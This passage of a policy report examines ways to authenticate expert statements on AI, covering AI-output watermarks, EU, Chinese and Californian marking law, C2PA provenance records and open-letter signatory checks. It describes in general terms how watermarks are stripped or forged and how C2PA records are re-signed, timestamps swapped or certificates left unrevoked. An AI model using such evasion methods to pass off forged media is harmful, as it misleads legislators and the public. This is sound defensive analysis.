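Marking helps expert testimony most when someone has faked a face or a voice. If the makers of the Loeb videos had used a generator that marks its output, YouTube could have looked for the mark automatically and labelled the channel on its first day.

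Even so, a mark in sound or video can weaken. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone adds echo and noise and loses fine detail. Poor video calls do similar damage. Designers can make a mark strong enough to survive this, but a stronger mark is easier to see or hear. A study of image and video marking published by the European Commission (2026) describes trade-offs between effectiveness, privacy, cost and the ability of different systems to work together.

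### Lost marks and forged marks

Text is easier to change than sound. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. In the imaginary committee above, that would mean 17 correct flags and still 9 false ones, so about a third of the accused would be innocent. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". Anthropic is slightly more hopeful and expects its mark to survive light editing, though not a complete rewrite. People also edit for honest reasons, so a mark can disappear without anyone trying to hide it.

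Forgery is a separate problem, and measures against removal can make it worse. Puccetti finds that no existing method does everything. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can change what a text says and the words will still appear to come from the company's model. A digital signature prevents this kind of forgery, but anyone can strip it off. Using both helps, but a forger can still remove the signature and then edit the watermarked text. Suppose Halloran's office uses a chatbot to summarise her findings, and a lobbyist deletes the word "no" from the summary. Losing one word in 300 would hardly affect the watermark, and a detector would still correctly report that AI had helped to write the text.

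Genuine evidence can carry a mark too. If a scientist writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate the text, Claude chooses every word of the submitted document. The translation therefore carries a watermark, even though the findings and opinions are the scientist's own. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people draft and Claude tidies up, although Anthropic says that simple proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

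Marking could burden some witnesses. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that only about one in five English speakers is a native speaker. If committees treated a mark as a sign of fraud, scientists from outside the English-speaking world would have to explain themselves most often. A mark on a genuine statement would also give its author a technical excuse to disown it later, a new form of the liar's dividend.

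### Who can read the marks

Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector recognises only Claude's mark, and OpenAI's detector recognises only OpenAI's. A clerk who wanted to rule out the main chatbots would have to use several detectors, and each one would add to the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent detectors, each wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text, nearly one honest submission in ten would be flagged by at least one of them.

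Access to detectors is limited too. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text for Claude's mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups that include regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Neither company names legislatures as a group, although a parliament's research service might qualify.

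There are good reasons to be cautious about giving people access to detectors. OpenAI points to the risk of missed marks and false alarms, and unlimited access would let forgers test their work until it passed. One of Puccetti's proposals is a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A user would submit a text once, and the verifier would look for signed records and then pass the text to each participating company's detector. This would suit a parliament well, but the companies would have to agree to it, and the detectors would need stricter thresholds to keep the combined false alarms down.

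### Generators that add no mark

Six of the nine services on Puccetti's list come from developers that have released the *weights* of a model, the numbers that define it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, or train it further. Google has made SynthID-Text freely available to developers of such models, but it runs as a separate step applied to the model's scores, so the person running the model decides whether to include it.

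Researchers are looking for marks that would stay with a model when it is shared. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) distinguishes marks added outside a model's computations from marks built into the model. A built-in mark would be harder to leave out, but further training could weaken it, and it would not affect the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

The gap is widest for the fakes that matter most here. Anyone can download a voice-cloning model such as Qwen's, so someone who wants to impersonate a scientist on the phone hardly needs a large company's service. A determined impersonator can choose a different generator even if a few companies make most of the ones in everyday use.

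### The impossibility proof

Better engineering may not produce a watermark that nobody can remove. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without making the output much worse. They prove that no strong watermark is possible under two main assumptions: the attacker can judge whether an altered output is still good, and can make small changes that often leave it good.

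The core of the argument is that any open question has a vast number of good answers, and a watermark can cover only a tiny share of them without constantly flagging human writing. An attacker who can move freely among the good answers will therefore almost certainly end up at an unmarked one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three watermarks for language models and removed all three with only minor loss of quality. They expect the attack's assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

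Other cryptographers have proved that certain watermarks cannot be removed, but their proofs assume that the attacker cannot produce text of the same quality without the marked model. That assumption may be reasonable for a long technical proof that only the best model could write, but it is a poor one for a 300-word letter in a professor's name, which a competent person could write in half an hour.

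### Why a weak mark may still help

Defenders of marking can accept all this and reply that few fakers are so capable. The operators of Acutus left their database open, the fake Loeb spoke in front of a stopped clock, and the impostor at *Science* tried the same deception on its main rival. People this careless would probably have left a watermark in place if their tools had added one. With the key to that watermark, the editors at *Science* could have had firmer evidence of AI use than a commercial detector's estimate based on writing style.

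This reply is mostly convincing, but its examples are skewed towards careless fakers, because they are the ones who get caught. We can infer little from the known cases about how many careful ones there are. A mark also makes it harder to produce fakes in bulk. Editing one letter by hand to remove the mark is easy, but doing the same for 5,000 letters in the names of different academics takes either a lot of work or a second, unmarked model. Gazis and colleagues treat watermarks as one layer of defence among several.

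Taking the absence of a mark as a sign of authenticity can mislead a committee. Suppose one submission in ten is machine-written, half of those come from generators that don't add a mark, and the committee's detector catches 95% of the rest. Among the submissions in which the detector finds no mark, about one in eighteen would still be machine-written. If the committee suspects a careful forger, finding no mark should barely change its view, because such a forger would probably avoid or remove the mark.

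### The law in December 2026

The EU has the broadest marking duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, but only as far as is "technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, after an amending law gave them more time. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

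The duty does not apply where the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. Nor does it apply to uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Puccetti notes that the Act never defines assistance. Correcting commas surely counts, and writing a whole submission from three bullet points surely does not, but much of what experts do with chatbots falls between the two.

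Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use the systems to disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work, and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. So a think tank could publish a carefully checked AI-drafted report on AI risk without a label, even though the text would still carry a hidden mark. The duties also do not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and people who intend to deceive will ignore them.

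A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Providers that sign it agree to combine marking methods, including digitally signed metadata and hidden watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by August. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Ropes & Gray point out that national authorities may interpret the Act differently, and Slaughter and May add that it could be hard to determine who is liable if someone spreads a deepfake after removing its mark.

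The effect of EU law outside the EU depends on the company. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to one region. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text only for users in the EU, and elsewhere leaves the choice to the businesses that build on its models. So a letter forged with ChatGPT in Ohio and sent to the US Senate would normally carry no text watermark.

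China acted earlier, with its first rules on synthetic media taking effect in 2023 and more detailed labelling measures following on 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible or audible labels to AI content that could mislead the public, including chatbot text, cloned voices and generated faces. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and names the provider. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when content is synthetic or seems to be. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. No one may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

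California's AI Transparency Act covers less. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start by seven months, to 2 August 2026. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create, give users the option of a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Act exempts services that offer only games, films, television or similar material that users did not make. It does not require marks in text, so it would not help a committee that received a forged letter.

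The 2025 amendments extend the Act to other businesses in stages. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly remove it. Websites that offer generators for download may not knowingly host one that omits the required disclosures. This rule is aimed at open-weight models, at least on sites within California's jurisdiction. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must let buyers attach a provenance record to what they capture, so the law will cover genuine recordings as well as synthetic ones.

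## The case for signing what people say

Geoffrey Hinton once hoped that people could label AI-generated material. In October 2024 he told an audience in Toronto that he now found it more plausible to show that real material is authentic. A political advert, for example, could carry a QR code linking to its makers' website. If the same video appears there, "all you have to do is know that that website is real", Hinton said, in a Canadian Press report published by the radio station CKOM.

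Marking relies on the people who make and use generators, so someone who wants to fake Hinton can pick a generator that adds no mark. Signing relies instead on honest speakers and institutions, who want others to recognise their words. A forger would have to break into a parliament's systems to put a video on its website or sign it with its secret key. The check doesn't weaken as generators improve, because it doesn't depend on finding traces of AI. A digital signature also works on text of any length, including Ruth Halloran's nine-word sentence about shutdown, which is too short for a watermark.

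A signature also makes a statement harder to disown. If a laboratory signs the video of its chief scientist's speech and the speech later embarrasses it, the laboratory can hardly call the video a deepfake without also claiming that someone stole its signing key.

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act on the safety of the most powerful AI models, wants software to sign media by default. In *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*, Smith (2025) reports that Bores compares deepfakes with online banking in the 1990s, when skeptics doubted that people would ever trust the internet with their money. HTTPS, which uses digital certificates to let a browser check that a website is genuine, changed that. Bores says basically the same technique works for images, audio and video, and recommends C2PA, the open standard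 for signed provenance records. Once most legitimate media carries such a record, people could distrust a file without one, as they would a banking site without a secure connection.

### Inside a C2PA record

C2PA is short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that writes the standard. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began the work in 2021. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) calls each record a *manifest*, although the public name is Content Credentials. Suppose a parliament films Halloran giving evidence and publishes the video with a record. The process has seven parts:

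1. **Statements about the file.** The parliament's software lists a series of *assertions*, such as the date of the recording, the equipment and the name of the committee.
2. **The hash.** One assertion contains a hash of the video. If someone attaches the record to a different video, the hash won't match.
3. **The signature and certificate.** The software gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it with the parliament's secret key. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the parliament.
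4. **The timestamp.** A separate service signs the parliament's signature together with the date and time. This shows that the signature existed by then, so people can still rely on it after the certificate expires.
5. **The list of trusted issuers.** C2PA keeps a list of the certificate authorities that checking software should accept, and another for timestamp services. Without such lists, a forger could set up a certificate authority and issue a certificate in the parliament's name.
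6. **The record of edits.** When someone changes the video in compatible software, the software adds a new signed record, which describes the change and refers to the earlier record.
7. **The viewer's check.** The viewer opens the file in a tool called a *validator*. The validator recomputes the hash, tests the signature, looks for the issuer on the trusted list and displays the results.

Little of this technology is new. The certificates, for instance, use the same format as those behind HTTPS. C2PA (2025) explains that its designers preferred "established & battle-tested technologies" so that existing systems could adopt the standard easily.

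### A hearing, a clip and a forgery

Halloran tells the committee, "We found no evidence that the model resisted shutdown." That evening the parliament publishes a signed video of the whole three-hour hearing. Anyone can verify that the holder of the parliament's key signed the video, that nobody has altered it since, and that the signature existed by the time on the stamp. They still have to take the parliament's word that the witness was Halloran, but this requires little trust if she testified in person.

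A broadcaster then cuts a 40-second clip from the video. Its editing software creates a new record that lists the cut and refers to the parliament's record, then signs it in the broadcaster's name. A viewer can establish that the broadcaster issued the clip and declared the parliament's video as its source. But a validator can check the clip only against the hash in the broadcaster's record, because the parliament's hash covers the full three hours of video. The viewer therefore has to trust the broadcaster to have edited fairly. If the broadcaster left out a sentence in which Halloran said that she had tested only one model, the record would show the cut, but not that it was misleading.

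Next, a stranger uses a voice clone to replace Halloran's sentence with "We found clear evidence that the model resisted shutdown", adjusts her lips to match and posts the result. What a viewer can establish depends on what the stranger did with the record:

- If the stranger left the broadcaster's record in place, the hash no longer matches. A validator reports that someone has changed the clip since the broadcaster signed it.
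- If the stranger deleted the record, the validator finds nothing to check. The viewer learns only that the file carries no proof of its source.
- If the stranger signed the clip again, the new record may be perfectly valid. It would name the stranger, or the app they used, in place of the broadcaster. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists such re-signing among the known attacks on C2PA. It would fool a viewer who looks for a badge without reading the name beside it.

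A sensible forger would delete the record, because the clip would then look like thousands of innocent reposts. The viewer can still use Hinton's method, which is to find the same moment in the official video on the parliament's website and listen. This takes about five minutes, longer than glancing at a badge, but an aide who is about to quote Halloran in a senator's speech has time for it.

### What a valid record leaves open

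A signature can't show whether Halloran's findings are right. C2PA's guiding principles limit the standard to checking that the statements in a record belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not changed. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains that valid provenance data does not prove the content true, and that viewers' trust in it depends on how much they trust the signer.

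A camera can also sign a picture of a picture. In September 2026 Apple published the design of Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs a photograph's data at the sensor, before any app can access it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that someone could photograph a screen. The signature would be genuine, since the phone did capture that light. The C2PA standard allows a camera to add a depth map, which might reveal a flat screen, but only if the camera measures depth and somebody checks the map.

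If a synthetic Halloran joins a hearing by video link and nobody on the committee notices, the parliament will sign the recording as usual, and every check of the signature will succeed. The signature accurately shows what the committee saw, but it can't show whether the witness was real, so someone has to check the witness's identity before the session starts.

The name in the record may not be the speaker's either. C2PA's list of trusted issuers covers authorities that certify hardware and software, so a record often identifies a product or the company that makes it. A video signed by a phone could show anyone. If the parliament signs Halloran's evidence, the signature commits the parliament but not Halloran. That is enough for a public hearing, where the institution can reliably confirm who spoke. It is of little use for an open letter, where readers need to know whether each person agreed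 to the text.

### Simpler ways to prove a source

Several older methods do part of the same job:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official copy with a published hash | The file is identical to the one on the institution's website. | Re-saving or shortening the file changes its hash, so people must compare clips by eye and ear. |
| Signed PDF | The key's holder issued this document, and nobody has altered it since. | The signature stays behind when someone copies the text into an article. |
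| Signed email | The message came from the holder of the key and arrived unchanged. | Most people don't sign their email, so a missing signature raises no alarm. |
| Personal identity credential | An issuer, such as a university, vouches that the key belongs to a named person. | A thief who steals the key can sign as that person. |

The official copy is the best of these for hearings, and some legislatures already provide it. The Senate put Kokotajlo's written testimony on its website, so an aide can check a surprising quotation without special software. An official recording can also expose ordinary misquotation, which C2PA does not address. If Tech Policy Press had signed the article with the garbled remark about "a pain from the heads of Congress", the signature would have been valid, because the site did publish those words. Readers would still have had to compare the article with the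 hearing to find out what Ohm had said.

Hinton's condition is that you know the website is real. An aide can easily meet it for a national parliament's site, but less easily for the site of a think tank they have never heard of. A forger can also print a QR code that leads to a convincing copy of the think tank's site at a slightly different address, so the aide is safer typing in an address they already know. Private briefings and telephone calls usually leave no official copy.

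*Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025) compares C2PA with S/MIME and PGP, the two main forms of signed email, which have existed for decades. S/MIME uses certificates from recognised authorities, while PGP users vouch for one another's keys. Both show whether someone has changed a message, but neither keeps a history of edits. A clerk who receives a letter straight from its author doesn't need that history. But signed email would have stopped the fake Caroline Williams only if the editors at *Science* had known that the real Williams signed her messages. Otherwise the impostor could have left the signature out or made a new PGP key in her name.

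A personal credential identifies the person speaking, which C2PA does not do when only a device or a company signs. Halloran's university could give her one after seeing her passport, and she could then use her own key to sign evidence, letters and videos. The two approaches can work together. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes the release of CAWG 1.2, a companion specification that lets creators add statements about their identity to Content Credentials. A video's credentials could then identify both Halloran and her camera.

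C2PA's particular advantage is that its record stays inside the file and can remain with a video through several editors. This matters for a clip that passes from a parliament to a news agency and then to a broadcaster. For a five-page submission that goes straight to a clerk, a signed PDF works just as well and has fewer ways to fail.

### Platforms that strip or hide the record

In October 2025 a reporter made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that it carried a C2PA record naming OpenAI as the issuer. The reporter then posted the video on eight social platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed users any notice, in a description they had to click to read. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

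The test file was a fake, not a signed genuine recording, but a platform that discards the record from a Sora video would probably discard it from the parliament's hearing too. That loss would be worse, because viewers may doubt a fake even without the record, while the hearing was signed precisely so that people could check it.

People can also remove a record by accident. The Decoder found that the download button on Sora's site kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved a copy without them. Young and colleagues recommend adding a hidden watermark that software can use to find a stored copy of a lost record, although the viewer's software has to look for the watermark.

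Two audits tested whether platforms label AI-made files, which they often can't do without reading a file's provenance record. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, replied that many platforms read C2PA data internally without showing it to users, and that he expected more of them to display it in the coming months.

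Parsons was partly right. When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced many of the failures to mismatched formats. Meta's generator put its AI label in an ordinary metadata field, which Instagram read, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA records, which Instagram apparently ignored. LinkedIn read the C2PA records but apparently ignored the ordinary field. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI correctly, so correct labelling is possible. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks the platforms have the talent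 and lack only the will.

Large platforms may soon have less choice about removing provenance data, at least in California, where a ban on knowingly removing it takes effect for them in January 2027. C2PA says TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. For now, a parliament should assume that the provenance record will not survive on social media, and should give every video an address on its own site that people can find without the record.

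### Nikon's cancelled certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to get the camera's valid signature onto images it had not captured. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to its message to customers in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. It then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as reported in Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

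Revoking a certificate cancels it before its expiry date, but this works only if the people who accept signatures check for cancellations. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) made this point in its title, and heise's *Photo news* noted that other verification sites continued to accept Horshack's falsified images.

The problem persisted into the following spring. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis of the standard, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When they later checked an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and a rival tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

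The standard makes this check optional to protect privacy. The one method it permits is for the validator to query a server about a single certificate, which can reveal whose files the viewer is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would instead let validators download a list of all revoked certificates and search it themselves, so nobody else would learn which certificate they were checking. C2PA forbids such lists. The critics seem to be right on this point, since their method would offer more security and more privacy.

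They found other weaknesses that could affect a hearing:

- **Dates.** The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Someone can therefore remove it and attach another. Last year's testimony about a model could seem to date from this week, after the company had replaced the model.
- **Unprotected details.** The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file outside the hash, for instance to allow the removal of a location later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false one without any warning.
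- **Expiry.** C2PA's specification states that people can go on checking a properly timestamped record indefinitely. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and committees cite testimony that is much older.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA is a promising idea but that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence. They too call the cryptography battle-tested, but they criticize C2PA's designers for combining sound parts badly.

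Microsoft helped to found C2PA, yet in the company's report Young and colleagues concede that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results, and that makers need to keep signing keys in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of the device's hardware. This is less of a problem for a parliament, which can keep its key on a well-guarded server rather than in a camera. But a parliament can't control which validators the public uses, or whether those validators would detect that it had cancelled a stolen key.

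### The standard and official guidance in late 2026

C2PA released the current version of the standard, 2.5, on 9 October 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues tested versions 2.2 to 2.4. They report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions and that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also extended the standard to plain text and live video. Software can now sign a live stream in segments, so a parliament doesn't have to wait until a hearing ends to sign the video.

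The conformance programme, which opened fully in October 2025, certifies products that follow the standard and lists them in a public register. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that Adobe founded to promote Content Credentials, argues that the programme earns confidence through "verifiable behavior". Golaszewski and colleagues disagree, reporting that certification relies largely on what companies say about their own products and that nobody examines the source code or tests how the products work. Young and colleagues note one improvement: the programme now assigns security levels to certificates. A validator could use these to tell whether a record came from a well-protected server or an insecure device.

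Adoption is hard to measure. When it announced version 2.3, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. This figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show what share of genuine recordings carry Content Credentials. By mid-2026 no dedicated camera had passed the conformance programme, though some phones had. Apple signs its Reference Image photographs with its own system, which gives validators another format to support.

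Governments have been encouraging but careful. In joint guidance, which *Authenticated Contradictions* summarises, several national cybersecurity agencies accept that C2PA strengthens attribution, but warn that the benefit depends on wide adoption and that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements. In October 2026 the British government began a trial of credentials on some of its own digital content, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials* invites the public to check that content with Adobe's Inspect tool, which had reported the revoked Nikon signature as valid. Adobe may have fixed this since, but a government should make sure that a validator recognises revoked certificates before sending people to it.

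### When a missing record counts against a file

Bores wants people to be skeptical of files with no record. Whether that makes sense depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose 1,000 clips of AI experts are circulating, 100 of them are fake, and none of the fakes has a record. If only 5% of the 900 genuine clips have kept their records, 955 clips lack one and 10.5% of those are fake. That is barely higher than the 10% of all clips that are fake, so a missing record is almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% of the genuine clips have kept their records, only 145 clips lack one and 69% of those are fake. Suspicion would then be reasonable, but rejecting all 145 would also reject 45 genuine clips.

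*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly argues that credentials deter removal only if people treat their absence as suspicious. That would require a fairly stable and centralised setting, where the parties are not trying to defeat the system and most hosts can preserve and read the records. HTTPS had an advantage here because a browser connects directly to the bank and checks the certificate automatically, whereas a video passes through many intermediaries before anyone watches it.

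Social media does not meet these conditions, but a parliament's own archive comes close. So it makes sense for an aide to treat a clip of a hearing as unconfirmed until they find the passage in the official recording. But treating every unsigned clip as fake would be a mistake. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told The Washington Post that the danger is a world in which people have to mistrust all video and photography until someone proves it real.

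A record can also make genuine material look suspect, which Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack. Someone could use an AI tool to tidy a patch of wall behind Halloran in the real clip, then post the result. The tool would correctly record that AI had altered the video, and a platform might then put an AI label on words that Halloran really said. The report suggests that validators show which part of the picture was edited, which would help viewers who check.

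Honest users already face a milder version of this problem. In November 2026 The New York Times confirmed that it had told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. It warned them that some features use AI in ways users may not notice, which could add metadata identifying a photograph as AI-generated. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) adds that, according to Adobe, users cannot turn the labels off when they use certain generative tools. An expert who removes a coffee cup from a portrait before sending it to a committee could find the portrait labelled as AI-generated too.

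A more serious objection comes from the human rights group WITNESS, which supports transparency rules for AI but warns that provenance records can become a tool of surveillance. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the group's report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary filmmaker uses software that writes C2PA records because her international distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed the software. Later she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. The record in her file could identify her even though she has never used AI.

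An engineer at an AI company who films the results of a failed safety test and sends the video to a senator's office would run the same risk. To address this, C2PA's specification strongly encourages software makers to let people control what goes into a record, but it does not require them to, and few people remember what they entered during setup a year ago. Apple promises that its system provides anonymity, but according to InfoQ, developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that this guarantee depends on Apple's cloud.

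Even a perfect privacy setting would leave the engineer with a bad choice if everyone adopted Bores's rule. Removing the record would protect the engineer's identity but make the video look suspect, while keeping it might get the engineer fired. The senator's staff could avoid this by confirming the source privately and then signing the video in the office's name. The public would have to trust the office instead of checking the engineer's identity, as readers trust a newspaper that quotes an unnamed official.

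## The case for checking the person

A senator's staff can privately confirm that an engineer works at an AI company without a watermark or a signing key, as long as they have a reliable way to reach the engineer. On this view, committees, summit organisers and scientific panels should check every important expert statement with its supposed author before relying on it, whatever the file looks like. They can do this because they choose whom to hear.

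The basic tool is a *separate-channel check*, confirming a message with its supposed author through contact details already known to be theirs, not those in the message. Suppose a committee receives a letter signed "Ruth Halloran" that withdraws her finding about shutdown. A clerk takes her number from last year's correspondence, calls her and asks whether she wrote it. Even a perfect clone of her voice would not help the forger, because the clerk's call goes to Halloran. The check works on letters, videos and short quotations, and it also catches forgeries made without AI, which a detector of synthetic media would miss.

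Checking with the person relies on an honest answer. A chief scientist who calls a genuine recording a deepfake would say the same to a clerk who asked. Checking is therefore better at exposing a forged statement than at defending a real one that the speaker wants to disown. When a speaker disowns a real statement, a signed official recording is stronger evidence.

Open letters on AI are the best test of such checks, because their organisers have to verify hundreds or thousands of signatories quickly and the results are public.

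### The false names on the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", a letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Before the press embargo lifted, the names at the top of the list of signatories included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but neither had signed. Gorrell describes asking the institute about the two names in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. An officer replied that they were fake and that staff had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name then appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule.

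VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports two more false signatories, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Few readers can have believed that Xi signed, since his entry misspelled "People's Republic". LeCun's name was more damaging because he was the kind of expert whose support would have impressed a legislator, and he disagreed with the letter. Altman's name was also plausible, and two months later he did sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

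The forgers typed other people's names into a web form, which required no AI. The institute told VICE that it had verified all signatories "through direct communication", which is hard to reconcile with the names it had to delete. A later notice on the letter limited that claim to signatures near the top of the list.

The false names also cast doubt on the real ones. People working in AI told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names and trusted none of the list. A Reuters reporter had to confirm that Elon Musk had signed, and the institute's president vouched for Yoshua Bengio. When the list showed more than 1,100 names, the institute stopped displaying new ones until its staff could catch up, though it kept collecting signatures. If the staff had checked the famous names before publishing them, those names would have appeared perhaps a day or two later, and LeCun would not have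 had to deny signing.

The Future of Life Institute has since described two levels of checking. Every published signature goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. The institute marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or can link to a public declaration by that person. The extra checking goes to the names that journalists and legislators are likely to quote, and the label lets readers see which names received it.

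### What an email address proves

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, released the statement that Altman did sign. Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Before the launch, the organisers had built a system that emailed each signer's work address and counted the signature only after the signer confirmed it.

Some real signers overlooked the message, so the organisers made it more prominent and warned people on the form to expect it. Staff had to check by hand other addresses that might not have belonged to the person named. They also had to decide who was prominent enough to list. New names took days to appear, and at least one supporter complained that public attention would fade first. CAIS also tells signers that it may contact them to verify their identity.

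Clicking a link in an email shows that the signer controls the mailbox. This is good evidence that the signer is Halloran if her university gave her the address. If the address is a free account with her name in it, the click shows almost nothing about who the signer is, since anyone could have opened the account.

The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, makes this difference visible. Its *Sign the Declaration* offers two routes. Signers can log in through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number and a public profile, and their signature carries a badge linked to that profile. Or they can request an emailed link, which earns a different badge if the address is at an academic domain. According to the declaration's *Verify by Email*, the link works once and expires after 20 minutes, so someone who breaks into the mailbox a week later cannot use it.

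Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* lists 4,443 names. Of the first 100, 74 have the ORCID badge, 11 have the email badge and 15 have neither. The 15 include a retired researcher, an engineer at a defence company and a master's student. Presumably most of them confirmed an ordinary email address. A rule that admitted only academic addresses would have excluded many such people, whereas the badges let readers judge.

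Anyone can register with ORCID and fill in a profile, so a forger could open one in Halloran's name. It would lack the record that her university and publishers have added to over the years, but a reader would have to follow the link to notice. If Halloran spots her name, she can complain through the form in Leiden Declaration's *Report*, which lists impersonation among its grounds. A moderator reviews the complaint within a few days. A complaint does not remove the name automatically, so opponents of a letter cannot remove its genuine signers just by reporting them.

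### When signers check one another

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute introduced a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus on its safety. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, and the institute later counted more than 134,000. One person spending two minutes on each would need more than two years of full-time work to check all 134,000 by hand.

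The statement's website instead asks signers to judge one another, using the details each person supplied and any social media accounts they linked. Automated filters remove obvious fakes. The site then weighs the judgments with an algorithm based on one that Srijan Kumar and colleagues published in 2016, which jointly estimates how trustworthy each person is and how reliably they judge others.

Let *r(u,v)* be the rating that signer *u* gives signer *v*, from −1 for certainly fake to +1 for certainly genuine. In the published version,

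goodness of *v* = the average of [fairness of *u* × *r(u,v)*] over everyone who rated *v*

fairness of *u* = 1 − the average of |*r(u,v)* − goodness of *v*| / 2 over everyone *u* rated

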